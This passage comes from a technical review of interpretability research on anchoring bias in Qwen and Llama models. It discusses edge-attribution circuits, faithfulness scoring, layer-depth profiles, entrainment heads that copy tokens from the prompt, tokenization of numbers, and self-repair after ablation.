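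They also tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. Removing a task's own circuit, found with integrated gradients, lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Those circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for every task. Edges may be more task-specific than nodes. In GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks often shared only 5% to 15% of their combined edges, compared with at least 25% of their nodes.

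Owusu and colleagues compared their circuits with random edges and with one another, but not with a circuit for a task other than anchoring. An edge that helps the model match any answer to its letter could rank highly in the anchoring task, because *m* is a difference between two letters' logits. One way to test this would be to rank the edges on ordinary multiple-choice questions and measure how much of the anchor's effect the resulting circuits recover. If they recovered nearly as much as the anchoring circuits, most of the edges in the anchoring circuits would be ones the model uses to answer multiple-choice questions in general, with or without an anchor.

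Ranking the edges on some questions and testing them on others would also help. Mueller and colleagues use separate sets of examples for the two steps, but Owusu and colleagues do not describe such a split. With hundreds of thousands of edges and 100 questions, some of the recovery could be specific to those questions.

### Any number or this number

The pair of prompts determines what an experiment of this kind can detect. Mueller and colleagues even say that the second prompt largely defines the task. Here one prompt has a number and the other has a row of Xs, so they differ both in whether a number is present and in its value.

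A component could respond to the first difference but not the second. For example, a head might detect a stray number in the prompt and make the model less sure of its answer. The correct option's logit would then fall, and *m* would fall by the same amount whether the slot machine stopped on 15 or 49. The head would score high for both anchors without pulling the estimate towards either, and it would make the circuits for low and high anchors look more alike than they are.

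The anchor's value affects the models' estimates, since low and high anchors moved the average in opposite directions. It is unclear how much of the circuit processes the value. Replacing the 15 with the 49, instead of with a row of Xs, would isolate that part of the circuit.

A different logit difference would help too, and would need no new prompts, because both anchors are already among the nine options:

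logit of high anchor − logit of low anchor

If the anchor's value pulls the answer toward it, this difference should rise after an anchor of 49 and fall after an anchor of 15. A general loss of confidence in the correct answer would leave the difference roughly unchanged. Ranking the edges by this difference and comparing the result with the ranking by *m* would show how much the edges behind the two signals overlap.

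### Scores above 1

Before calculating the areas, Owusu and colleagues clipped every faithfulness score to the range from 0 to 1. A circuit's unclipped score can fall outside that range. In the tuned Qwen, the circuit with 5% of the edges scored 1.066 for high anchors. The highest unclipped score they report is 1.863, for low anchors in the same model, using the edge ranking from the base version.

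Low anchors lower *m* by 3.69 in that model. A score of 1.863 means the circuit restored the full 3.69 and raised *m* by another 3.2. The partly patched model therefore favoured the correct answer over the anchor far more strongly than the real model does without an anchor. Clipping reduces the circuit's score to 1, the same score as a circuit that reproduces the model exactly.

A circuit can overshoot when it includes the edges that favour the correct answer but omits edges that normally suppress it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such omissions can make an analysis look complete when it has found only half of the relevant components.

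Mueller and colleagues also offer a measure that avoids this problem, the area between the faithfulness curve and the line at 1. A score of 1.863 then counts as an error of 0.863, the same as recovering only 0.137 of the effect. They recommend the area under the curve for finding components that improve a model's performance, and the distance from 1 for explaining everything the model does in a task, including unwanted behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, gives the same advice. Anchoring is unwanted behaviour, so the distance from 1 would have been the better choice.

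Even that distance can hide errors, because each faithfulness score comes from values of *m* averaged over all the questions. If the anchor's effect were the same size on every question, a circuit that overshot it by 50% on half of the questions and fell short by 50% on the other half would score a perfect 1. Scoring each question separately would reveal these errors.

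## Which layers and connections carry the anchor

Even the top 5% of edges are too many to examine one at a time, so Owusu and colleagues worked out which layers the scores come from, which kinds of component the highest-scoring edges join, and how much the ranking changes with a different anchor or a different version of the model. These results all use edges scored with integrated gradients.

### Later in Qwen, earlier in Llama

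To measure depth, Owusu and colleagues ignored the sign of each score and added up the scores of all the edges that start in a given layer:

layer's share = sum of |edge score| over edges that start in the layer / sum of |edge score| over all edges

Because Qwen has fewer layers than Llama, they compared relative depth, which runs from 0 to 1, and summarised each profile by its centre:

centroid = sum over layers of (relative depth × layer's share)

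If 60% of the score came from a layer a quarter of the way up and 40% from one three quarters of the way up, the centroid would be 0.45.

In both versions of Qwen, the middle and late layers have the largest shares of the score. In both versions of Llama, the score is concentrated in earlier layers and drops sharply after the middle. Low and high anchors produce almost the same profile. Within each model, the two profiles have a correlation above 0.99, and their centroids differ by less than 0.01, about a third of a layer.

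Early layers have more outgoing edges, which tilts these profiles towards them. Components in earlier layers can feed more of the network, so about three quarters of all edges start in its first half. If every edge had the same score, the centroid would be about a third of the way up. Llama's early concentration is therefore partly expected from the edge counts alone, although they would produce a gradual decline rather than a sharp drop. Qwen's profile is more striking because its later layers have the largest shares despite having fewer edges.

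A layer's share shows where the network sends the signal from, which may not be where the bias begins. In the toy network from the patching explanation, the anchor's value goes from layer 1 to layer 3, then to layer 6, then to the output. If those three edges had equal scores, layers 1 and 3 would together get two thirds of the total, even though the estimate doesn't change until layer 6. Sorting the edges by where they end would shift the whole profile toward later layers. Conversely, Qwen's late layers could be passing on an estimate that the anchor had already shifted in layer 5.

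### What the edges connect

The edges also differ in the components they join. The table gives each type's percentage of all edges and of the top 5%. The ranges cover the base and tuned versions and both anchors.

| Edge | Qwen, all | Qwen, top 5% | Llama, all | Llama, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to attention | 95.0 | 68.0–69.5 | 95.7 | 78.8–80.3 |
| MLP to attention | 3.4 | 19.0–19.8 | 3.0 | 11.7–12.5 |
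| Attention to MLP | 1.2 | 10.4–11.0 | 1.1 | 6.5–7.3 |
| MLP to MLP | under 0.1 | 0.6–0.7 | under 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Token embeddings to attention | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4–0.5 |

Edges between two attention heads still make up most of the circuit, but the share of edges between heads and MLP blocks grows substantially. Owusu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks contribute mainly through their connections with attention, not with one another.

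Qwen's circuit, the top 5% of its edges, contains about 47,000 edges. Only 0.6% of these, roughly 280, connect one MLP to another, but the model has very few such edges. It has 28 MLP blocks and each can feed every later one, which makes 378 edges. So about three quarters of Qwen's MLP-to-MLP edges are in the circuit, compared with fewer than 4% of the edges between heads. The same calculation for Llama gives about 80% and 4%.

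This doesn't show that MLP blocks are the main carriers of the anchor either. The MLP block in each layer of Qwen is a single component, while the attention is split into 28 heads, each with three separate inputs. Dividing the same signal among more edges lowers each edge's score. MLP blocks may also rank highly for almost any task, as Li and Subramani found with circuits made of whole components.

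Direct edges from the token embeddings to attention heads are rare in both families. Their share roughly doubles in Llama's circuits and falls by more than half in Qwen's, which fits the earlier profile in Llama.

### Two thirds of the edges in common

Two circuits can lie at the same depth without having any edges in common. Owusu and colleagues therefore compared the top 5% of edges for low anchors with the top 5% for high anchors, using two measures:

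shared fraction = edges in both circuits / edges in one circuit

Jaccard similarity = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

If two 100-edge circuits share 68 edges, the shared fraction is 0.68. Together they contain 132 different edges, so their Jaccard similarity is 68/132, or about 0.52.

Low-anchor and high-anchor circuits share 66–71% of their edges, depending on the model. The base and tuned versions of a model share 64–66% for the same anchor. Two random circuits of this size would share only about 5%, so the anchoring circuits are clearly related. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) found an overlap of 13–18% between circuits for different datasets, though it selected 5% of a model's parameters instead of its edges.

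Edges that rank highly for both anchors may not be specific to anchoring. They could match answers to letters or respond to any number. The near-identical depth profiles may not be specific to anchoring either. They would be stronger evidence if an unrelated task in the same model had a different profile.

### Borrowed circuits

Sharing edges also doesn't guarantee that two circuits do the same job. To test whether they do, Owusu and colleagues ranked the edges in one setting and measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuit in another. The table gives the results for the top 5% of edges. A score of 1 means that the circuit recovers exactly the anchor's whole effect on the logit difference.

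| Tested on | Own ranking | Ranking from other anchor | Ranking from other version | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 | 0.777 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 | 1.044 |
| Llama base, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 | 0.667 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 | 0.540 |
| Qwen base, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 | 0.442 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 | 1.038 |
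| Llama base, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.561 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 | 0.568 |

Circuits generally transfer better between anchors than between versions of a model. For low anchors in the base Qwen, the high-anchor ranking does slightly better than the low-anchor one, but the tuned version's ranking lowers faithfulness from 0.917 to 0.291. The two versions' circuits share about two thirds of their edges, so the remaining third must matter a lot, either alone or combined with the rest.

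Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with a stable circuit. In the tuned Qwen, the low-anchor circuit scores 0.890 on low anchors, while the circuit borrowed from high anchors scores 1.743. The borrowed circuit is worse because it overshoots 1 by 0.743, while the original falls short by 0.110. In the tuned Llama, however, the borrowed circuit is better, at 0.807 against 0.408. In four of the eight rows, the ranking from the other anchor comes closer to 1 than the model's own ranking.

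Changing both the anchor and the version harms faithfulness less than changing the version alone, so faithfulness doesn't depend only on how similar two settings are. The average distance from 1 is 0.18 for a model's own ranking, 0.29 for the other anchor's, 0.46 for the other version's, and 0.32 when both change.

These irregularities probably come from how the circuits are built. The method scores each edge separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, without searching for the set that works best together. Some edges raise the logit difference and others lower it, so a small change in the ranking can upset the balance. The exact score of a 5% circuit is therefore weak evidence about how a model works. Repeating the ranking on different halves of the 100 questions would show how much the scores vary by chance.

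Larger circuits transfer more consistently between low and high anchors. When Owusu and colleagues averaged the transfers in both directions in the tuned Qwen, faithfulness was 0.730 with 5% of the edges, 0.964 with 10% and 1.000 with 20%. (They clipped scores at 1 before averaging, so the 0.730 is the average of the 0.461 and a 1.743 counted as 1.) In circuits with only 1% of the edges, the low-anchor and high-anchor rankings shared 63–69% of their edges, but the borrowed circuits recovered between 2.5% and 36.5% of the effect. Recovery therefore changes much more between 1% and 5% than the overlap, which stays nearly the same.

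The area under the faithfulness curve shows little of this because it depends mainly on large circuits. For low anchors in the base Qwen, the area is still 0.910 with the tuned version's ranking and 0.971 with the base model's own.

Tuning therefore seems to leave the signal in broadly the same place but change which edges matter most. Similarly, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) located one step of factual recall at layer 19 in both Llama-2-7B and its chat version. Because the important edges can change, a developer's fix aimed at particular edges in a base model may not work after tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found circuits for maths tasks both before and during fine-tuning, and those with 5% of the edges usually had a faithfulness above 80%. This doesn't rule out the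 problem, because a new circuit can work well even if its edges have changed.

### Agreement on Llama, but no general rule

Huang and colleagues traced anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the anchor's own tokens mattered only before the middle layers. Owusu and colleagues studied the same model, and their edge scores for it also fall sharply after the middle, so the two studies broadly agree.

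The edge scores also include the last position, where Huang and colleagues could have missed a late effect. These scores make a large late contribution in Llama look less likely.

The agreement is still narrow, because only four of the questions Huang and colleagues traced had an irrelevant number, the only kind of anchor in the edge study. The tuned Llama is also the model in which high anchors' effect on the logit difference is least informative about their effect on the estimate. The studies' results agree about where the model processes the number, but much less clearly about where the number changes the estimate.

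In Qwen, which Huang and colleagues did not trace, the edge scores lie mostly in the middle and late layers. Their conclusion that anchoring is shallow may hold for Llama, but it can't be a general rule. Two model families are too few to establish which pattern is more common.

### Why might Qwen be later?

Anchors change the logit difference more in Qwen than in Llama, but this doesn't explain the difference in depth. High anchors in the tuned Llama and low anchors in the base Qwen lower the logit difference by similar amounts, yet each model still shows its family's depth profile.

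A more promising explanation is that the model families choose a letter at different depths. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) ran models on the same multiple-choice question with the options in two different orders, then copied the hidden state at the last position from one run to the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, layer 24 largely determined which letter the model chose, through a single attention head. The same layer mattered for hard questions and for simply copying a colour named in the prompt. The key layers differed even between models of similar size.

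Owusu and colleagues measure anchoring as the difference between two letters' logits, so the anchor has to act through whatever edges turn a preferred value into a letter. If Qwen2.5-7B makes this conversion in later layers than Llama, its anchoring profile will also be later, regardless of where the anchor first affects the estimate. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the tuned Llama but only smaller versions of Qwen, so their results don't show whether Qwen2.5-7B converts later. Scoring the edges of both models on prompts that have no anchor and differ only in the order of the options would test this directly.

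Qwen may also rely more on late layers in other tasks. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, studied the tuned versions of both models on school maths problems. They had each model write out a solution, then copied the hidden state of one token from it into the last position of a prompt that asked for the answer alone. This produced the correct answer most often at layer 17 in Llama (32.7% of attempts) and at the final layer in Qwen (35.3%). The contrast resembles the one in anchoring, although these prompts had no anchors or lettered options. It is small, since Llama's success rate fell only from 31.4% in the middle layers to 30.0% in the late ones.

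Whether the most important layers come later in Qwen than in Llama depends on the task and the measure. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used causal tracing to study factual recall and found the strongest effects in early attention layers in Qwen models and in early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models. *ADEPT* (2025) measured how important each layer's parameters are and found the opposite of the anchoring result, with importance concentrated in roughly the first ten layers of Qwen models but spread into later layers in Llama3-8B.

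### One token or two

The families also split numbers into tokens differently. Newer Llama models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, while Qwen models split numbers into single digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). For example, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 99 and 100 are one token each in Llama-3, but two and three tokens in Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so it would split 2500 into 250 and 0.

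When the slot machine stops on 49, Llama therefore receives one token and Qwen receives a 4 and then a 9. Information can't flow back from the 9 to the 4, so the whole number first becomes available at the last digit. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reads numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at that position. Either an attention head brings the 4 to the position of the 9, or later heads collect the two digits separately. The same applies to the numbers in the nine options.

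If combining digits took many layers, that could explain why Qwen's profile is later. Owusu and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, and the evidence on how models join tokens mostly counts against it.

Models seem to join the pieces of split words in the first few layers. In Llama2-7B, *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that tokens pay extra attention to the earlier pieces of their own word in layers 1 and 2, but not in the layers just after. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested this by patching the attention output of layer 1 between pairs of inputs with different beginnings. The patch closed 50.8% of the gap between the two inputs' final representations for artificially split words, but only 6.2% for pairs of ordinary words. If digits combine as quickly, splitting 49 in two would delay Qwen by a layer or two, far too little to move its profile from the early layers to the middle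 and late ones.

Models gather information about the parts of a number at its last token, even though digits might not behave like pieces of words. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes on numbers of two to six tokens in ordinary text. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a probe on the last token of a number identified the token before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and was close to zero for a token five places back. The models in this study all have multi-digit tokens, so the result may not apply to Qwen. Probes also can't show that a model uses the information they detect.

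Another experiment suggests that how numbers are split into tokens matters less in the input than in the output. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) describes small transformers trained to add three-digit numbers. The experiment separately varied the input and output formats, using either single digits or whole-number tokens for each. Models with the same output format learned in similar ways, whatever their input format. Just before the answer, probes could find only the next digit in models that wrote single digits, but all three digits in models that wrote whole numbers.

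In the anchoring task, both Qwen and Llama answer with one letter, so the way they write numbers has no direct effect. It could have an indirect effect, because Qwen learned to write numbers digit by digit and Llama in groups of digits, and Baeumel and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of training shapes how a model represents numbers internally. Even so, the two families may differ less internally than in their tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that models with multi-digit tokens, including Llama 3 8B, process addition digit by digit internally, and that Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens, has similar separate pathways for each digit position.

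Researchers could test the hypothesis with questions whose nine options are the numbers 1 to 9, so that every anchor and option is a single token in both families. If Qwen's profile stayed late, splitting numbers into digits could not be the immediate cause. They could also give Llama anchors of four or more digits, which it has to split, and check whether its profile moves later. A broader comparison could add Gemma and Mistral models, which use single digits like Qwen, and OLMo 2 and Pythia, which use multi-digit tokens like Llama. If the profiles grouped by tokenization across all six families, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to something else about Qwen.

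## Copying from the prompt as a possible mechanism

Most of the edges in Owusu and colleagues' circuits run between attention heads, and the simplest thing a head could do with an anchor is copy it. If a model gives "49" a higher score only because "49" has already appeared, its estimates will shift towards 49 on average, even if it still computes the answer the same way.

### Contextual entrainment

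Models do have a habit of this kind. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call it contextual entrainment: a model gives higher scores to any token that has already appeared in the prompt. They put a short context before a question such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" and measured how the score of one word from the context changed. They used four kinds of context:

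- A related context is a true statement of the same type, such as "On the inside, bananas are white."
- An irrelevant context is a true statement of another type, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- A random context is a single word, such as "Promotion".
- A counterfactual context is a false statement, such as "On the inside, bananas are green."

All four types of context raised the word's logit. In Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant contexts raised it by 4.92 on average and random ones by 4.01. Counterfactual contexts had a stronger effect than true statements of the same type, so the meaning of the context also matters.

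Niu and colleagues report that the probability of such a word can rise 10- to 100-fold. For random words, it rose from 0.034% to about 0.35% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.0035% to about 0.35% in its instruction-tuned version. Even after a hundredfold rise, the model is very unlikely to answer with that word. An anchor is often much more probable to begin with, because it is a plausible answer. Adding 4 to the logit of an answer that starts at 10% would raise its probability to 86%.

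Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, also copy, but only when there is a cue. If A is followed by B in the prompt and A then appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. The slot-machine prompt has no such cue unless the text just before the answer repeats something like "stopped on". Entrainment doesn't need a cue, although some of Niu and colleagues' contexts contain one. In both "bananas are white" and "They are", "are" comes before the colour, so an induction head could be promoting "white". The random words are better evidence of entrainment because no earlier phrase acts as a cue for them.

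In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying depends on an earlier cue by removing the cue and keeping the copied word in the same position. Copying became weaker but did not disappear, and the same heads could copy with or without a cue.

### Switching the heads off

Niu and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the heads responsible. The model has 1,024 heads, far too many to test every combination, so they gave each head a switch that either keeps its output or sets it to zero, and trained the switches by gradient descent. The training minimised this quantity:

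loss = logit of distracting word − logit of correct answer + penalty for heads switched off

During training, each switch is set on or off at random, with a probability that is learned. The gradient is calculated as if the switch could also take values in between. Niu and colleagues repeated the search for 15 relations, such as a country and its capital. It selected 30 to 110 heads, or roughly 3–10% of the total.

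For questions about capitals, it selected 36 heads. With every head working, a related context raised the wrong capital's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 and its rank among possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th. With the 36 heads switched off, the same context raised the logit only from 7.87 to 8.01. This is strong evidence that these heads are needed for entrainment on such questions.

The heads may do other things too. The training also rewards a higher score for the correct answer. With the heads off, the correct capital scored 13.20 higher than the wrong one, compared with 10.76 higher in the intact model with no context. Niu and colleagues found that turning the heads off did little damage to the model's other abilities, but they mainly counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three. On questions about which country a landmark is in, the share of correct first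 choices fell from 72.0% to 54.5%. They consider first-choice accuracy too unstable a measure, though a user sees only the first choice.

The selected heads also vary between searches. Five further searches on capitals each found between 60 and 96 heads, and any two of these searches shared 32–55% of their combined heads, compared with the 3–5% expected by chance.

### Are the heads specific to one kind of question?

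Testing whether entrainment causes anchoring requires attention heads that copy from the prompt regardless of the question's topic. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to each relation, but two later studies found that many are shared across relations.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured entrainment for whole sentences in 26 models and looked for the attention heads involved in six of them. In those six, putting a sentence in the prompt raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely on average. They trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations, then kept the heads that at least eight of the masks switched off. These make up 2–4% of each model's heads.

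Switching off the shared heads reduced the effect from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. The masks trained for a single relation reduced the effect to 0.05. By Liu and Chu's own figures, the shared heads account for about half of entrainment, although they write that these heads, 2–4% of the total, control it. Removing the shared heads also lowered accuracy without any context by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the masks trained on one relation.

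Their measure probably includes some induction. To score a sentence, they feed the model the sentence's earlier words one at a time, so from the second word on, an induction head has a repeated phrase to match. The same could happen with anchors in Qwen, which splits 49 into two tokens. Once the model has written the 4, an induction head could supply the 9.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied 19 kinds of relation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt put a true statement about something else before the question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead came back when they switched heads off:

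recovery = gain in the correct answer's lead from switching heads off / loss in its lead from the added statement

The 80 heads that ranked highest on a mixture of all the relations had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 for heads chosen on the exact relation being tested. Scores above 1 mean that removing the heads does more than cancel the distraction. Of those 80 heads, 75 also appeared in the top 80 for at least one single relation, so there does seem to be a shared core. But when Zheng and Shi excluded those 80 heads and took the next 80 from searches on similar relations, recovery was still 0.96. The model evidently has many heads that researchers can remove with much the same effect.

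None of these relations has a number as its answer, so it remains to be shown that the same heads copy numbers.

### What copying can and cannot explain

Copying explains well why a model's answer sometimes repeats the anchor exactly or nearly so. The model only needs to copy when gpt-oss-120b roughly repeats the anchor as its estimate of an invented quantity, or when Qwen3-VL-8B gives a photograph exactly the score written on it. Copying would also explain why a number from a slot machine has any effect, since entrainment doesn't depend on relevance. The number may even have a stronger effect than a random word, because it is the right type of word for any question that asks for a number. *The Intrusion Pathway* found that some heads that locate answers attended strongly to any word of the right type, such as a city when the question asked for a capital, even if the surrounding sentence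 was about something else, but largely ignored unrelated words.

Copying explains estimates less well when they move only part of the way toward the anchor. If a model's answer is 27 without an anchor and 33 with an anchor of 49, a higher score for "49" doesn't explain the 33. Copying works worst as an explanation when the anchor is not a possible answer. If the 514 in Huang and colleagues' Eiffel Tower question moves an answer from 15 to 18, the model hasn't copied it. Huang and colleagues also discarded the most extreme answers, so occasional outright copies would not have affected their results much.

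The multiple-choice questions used by Owusu and colleagues raise a different problem because the model answers with a letter, so a higher score for the token "49" doesn't favour any option. Some component has to connect the slot machine's 49 with the 49 in the list of options and then with its letter, which is more than entrainment as Niu and colleagues define it.

If such a component exists and only raises the score of the matching option, a high anchor can only raise the average answer, because the anchors are generally at the ends of the list. A high anchor raised the average answer on 95 of the 100 questions in the base Qwen and 87 in the base Llama, but on only 65 in the tuned Llama. Something other than a preference for the matching option must be affecting the tuned model's answers, though it could be instability rather than a pull towards the anchor.

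Irrelevant text can also weaken the correct answer without promoting another. *The Intrusion Pathway* reports that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Kukreja and colleagues gave high scores to heads that attended more to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the correct answer. These heads did promote words from the irrelevant text, but most of the drop in the correct answer's logit came from weaker contributions by the question's own tokens. None of the 20 highest-scoring heads was in Niu and colleagues' entrainment set. If anchors have a similar effect, something other than copying causes part of the fall in Owusu and colleagues' logit difference.

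The effect of model size also fits poorly with copying. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the boost to a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97 logits, and the boost from irrelevant sentences grew slightly. The boost from false statements about the subject of the question fell from 9.69 to 2.30. If anchoring on irrelevant numbers came from copying a meaningless token, it should be stronger in larger models, but in Huang and colleagues' data it is weaker. This is only weak evidence against copying, because the two studies used different models, and a larger model may be so confident in its answer that even a bigger boost to the anchor doesn't change it.

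### Two distributions with the same average

The alternative to copying is a graded pull, in which the anchor makes values nearer to it more likely, including values the prompt never mentions. The usual measures of anchoring can't reliably distinguish the two. In this invented example, a model divides its probability among six answers to the slot-machine question. Copying adds 2.5 to the logit of 49 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The graded pull leaves the probability of 49 unchanged but shifts probability among the other answers towards higher values.

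| Answer (days) | Control prompt | After 49, copying | After 49, graded pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5% | 4.1% | 1% |
| 21 | 20% | 16.3% | 7% |
| 27 (correct) | 48% | 39.2% | 33% |
| 33 | 20% | 16.3% | 39% |
| 39 | 5% | 4.1% | 18% |
| 49 (anchor) | 2% | 20.0% | 2% |
| Average | 27.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Average without 49 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 31.0 |

The expected-value shift is 4.0 days in both cases. The copying model's most likely answer is still 27, and it occasionally outputs 49, whereas the other model's most likely answer is now 33. A researcher who reported only the shift, as Valencia-Clavijo did for behaviour, could not tell which had happened.

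Using medians only partly solves the problem. Here the median stays at 27 with copying and rises to 33 with the graded pull. But if the answers are more varied, copying can also move the median part of the way toward the anchor. When a fifth of the answers are copies of a high anchor, the median of the whole sample is at the 62.5th percentile of the other answers. An Anchor Index of 0.4 is therefore compatible with some copying.

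The logit difference separates copying from the graded pull, but it is more sensitive to copying. In the example, copying lowers the correct answer's lead over the anchor by 2.5, while the graded pull lowers it by only 0.4. Owusu and colleagues ranked edges by their effect on this lead. If a model does both, their circuits will mostly show the copying, and the edges behind the graded pull could rank too low to be included.

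In real models, copying and a graded pull toward the anchor may also overlap. Where a model writes numbers digit by digit, copying the 4 of 49 makes every answer from 40 to 49 more likely, which could look like a graded pull. Heads may also copy more than the exact token. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, the output of copying heads favoured words associated with the copied word more than the word's own vector would. If a head that copies "49" also promotes 45 and 50, a single mechanism could cause both exact repetition and some movement to nearby values. A move from 27 to 33 would be harder to explain this way.

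### A test that nobody seems to have run

The most direct way to settle the question is to switch off entrainment heads while a model answers anchored questions. Llama-3.1-8B is the obvious choice, because the searches have already covered it and it reads numbers of up to three digits as one token. The test would have three steps:

1. Select the heads using prompts without anchors, from a mixture of relations, so that the choice doesn't depend on the effect being tested.
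2. Ask each question after a low number, a high number and a row of Xs, first with the heads on and then with them off. Repeat this with random heads from the same layers.
3. Measure the extra probability of the exact anchor and, separately, how far the average of the other answers moves.

If copying causes anchoring, turning off the entrainment heads should remove both the extra probability of the exact anchor and the graded pull toward it. If only the extra probability disappears, the graded pull doesn't depend on these heads. If neither changes, entrainment heads contribute little to anchoring. Answers to the control prompts should stay roughly the same when the heads are off, since a model that can no longer process the question properly might also stop anchoring.

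The first result could be ambiguous, because the same heads might bring the number to the last position both for copying and for a later layer that adjusts the estimate. Switching them off would then remove both effects. To separate the two, a researcher could use patching to restore the heads' output and block only its direct contribution to the logits. This would stop direct copying but still let later layers use the number.

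As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test. The closest is *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026), which tested how vision-language models estimate the slant of a surface in a picture. The models kept giving a few fixed answers, such as 0° or 45°. The paper calls these anchors, but they are the models' own defaults, not values from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues disabled each of the 1,360 attention heads in two Qwen models, one at a time, but the pattern remained each time. Disabling one head made the model start answering −23°, an example value from the prompt.

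That experiment is weak evidence about numbers in a prompt, but it shows the risk of testing one head at a time when several may do the same job. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) supports the same concern. It studied heads that copy a number from a model's written reasoning into its final answer. In Llama, the copying depended on a few heads in layers 10 to 15, while in Qwen it was spread over many more. A test that switched off five heads might detect the copying in Llama but wrongly suggest that copying plays no part in Qwen.

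Researchers could look for copying without examining the network's internals, using Valencia-Clavijo's probabilities for whole percentages. If the models copy the anchor, "65%" should gain far more probability than "64%" and "66%" when the anchor changes from 10 to 65. If the anchor's pull instead weakens gradually with distance, all three should gain similar amounts.

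## What patching and attribution cannot show about the origin of a bias

Removing an important attention head can have little effect on a model's output, because later parts of the network compensate. Better prompts and more careful scoring don't solve this problem, and even well-run studies of anchoring face several others.

### Later layers can make up for a loss

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative, such as zeros or its output on an unrelated prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the answer's logit while every other component stays fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they ablate the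 layer and let everything after it respond.

On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation should also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was ablated. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's favoured answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

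Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing with single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They define it as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalisation. The model divides the final hidden state by a measure of its size, so if removing a head's output shrinks the state, the remaining contributions are scaled up without any other component taking over the head's function.

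### Backups or counterweights?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what the other components are doing before the ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as dormant backups. Their main example is GPT-2 Small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do much of the name copying. Ablating all three changes Mary's 2.57-logit lead over John by only 0.28 logits, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

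Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranks a backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 58% for integrated gradients, the type of score that Owusu and colleagues used. Guessing would give 50%.

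Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the backups are dormant. They had four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carry just over half of the verdict. They then turned the signal in those neurons down in steps and measured what other components contributed at each step:

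contribution = fixed part + γ × λ

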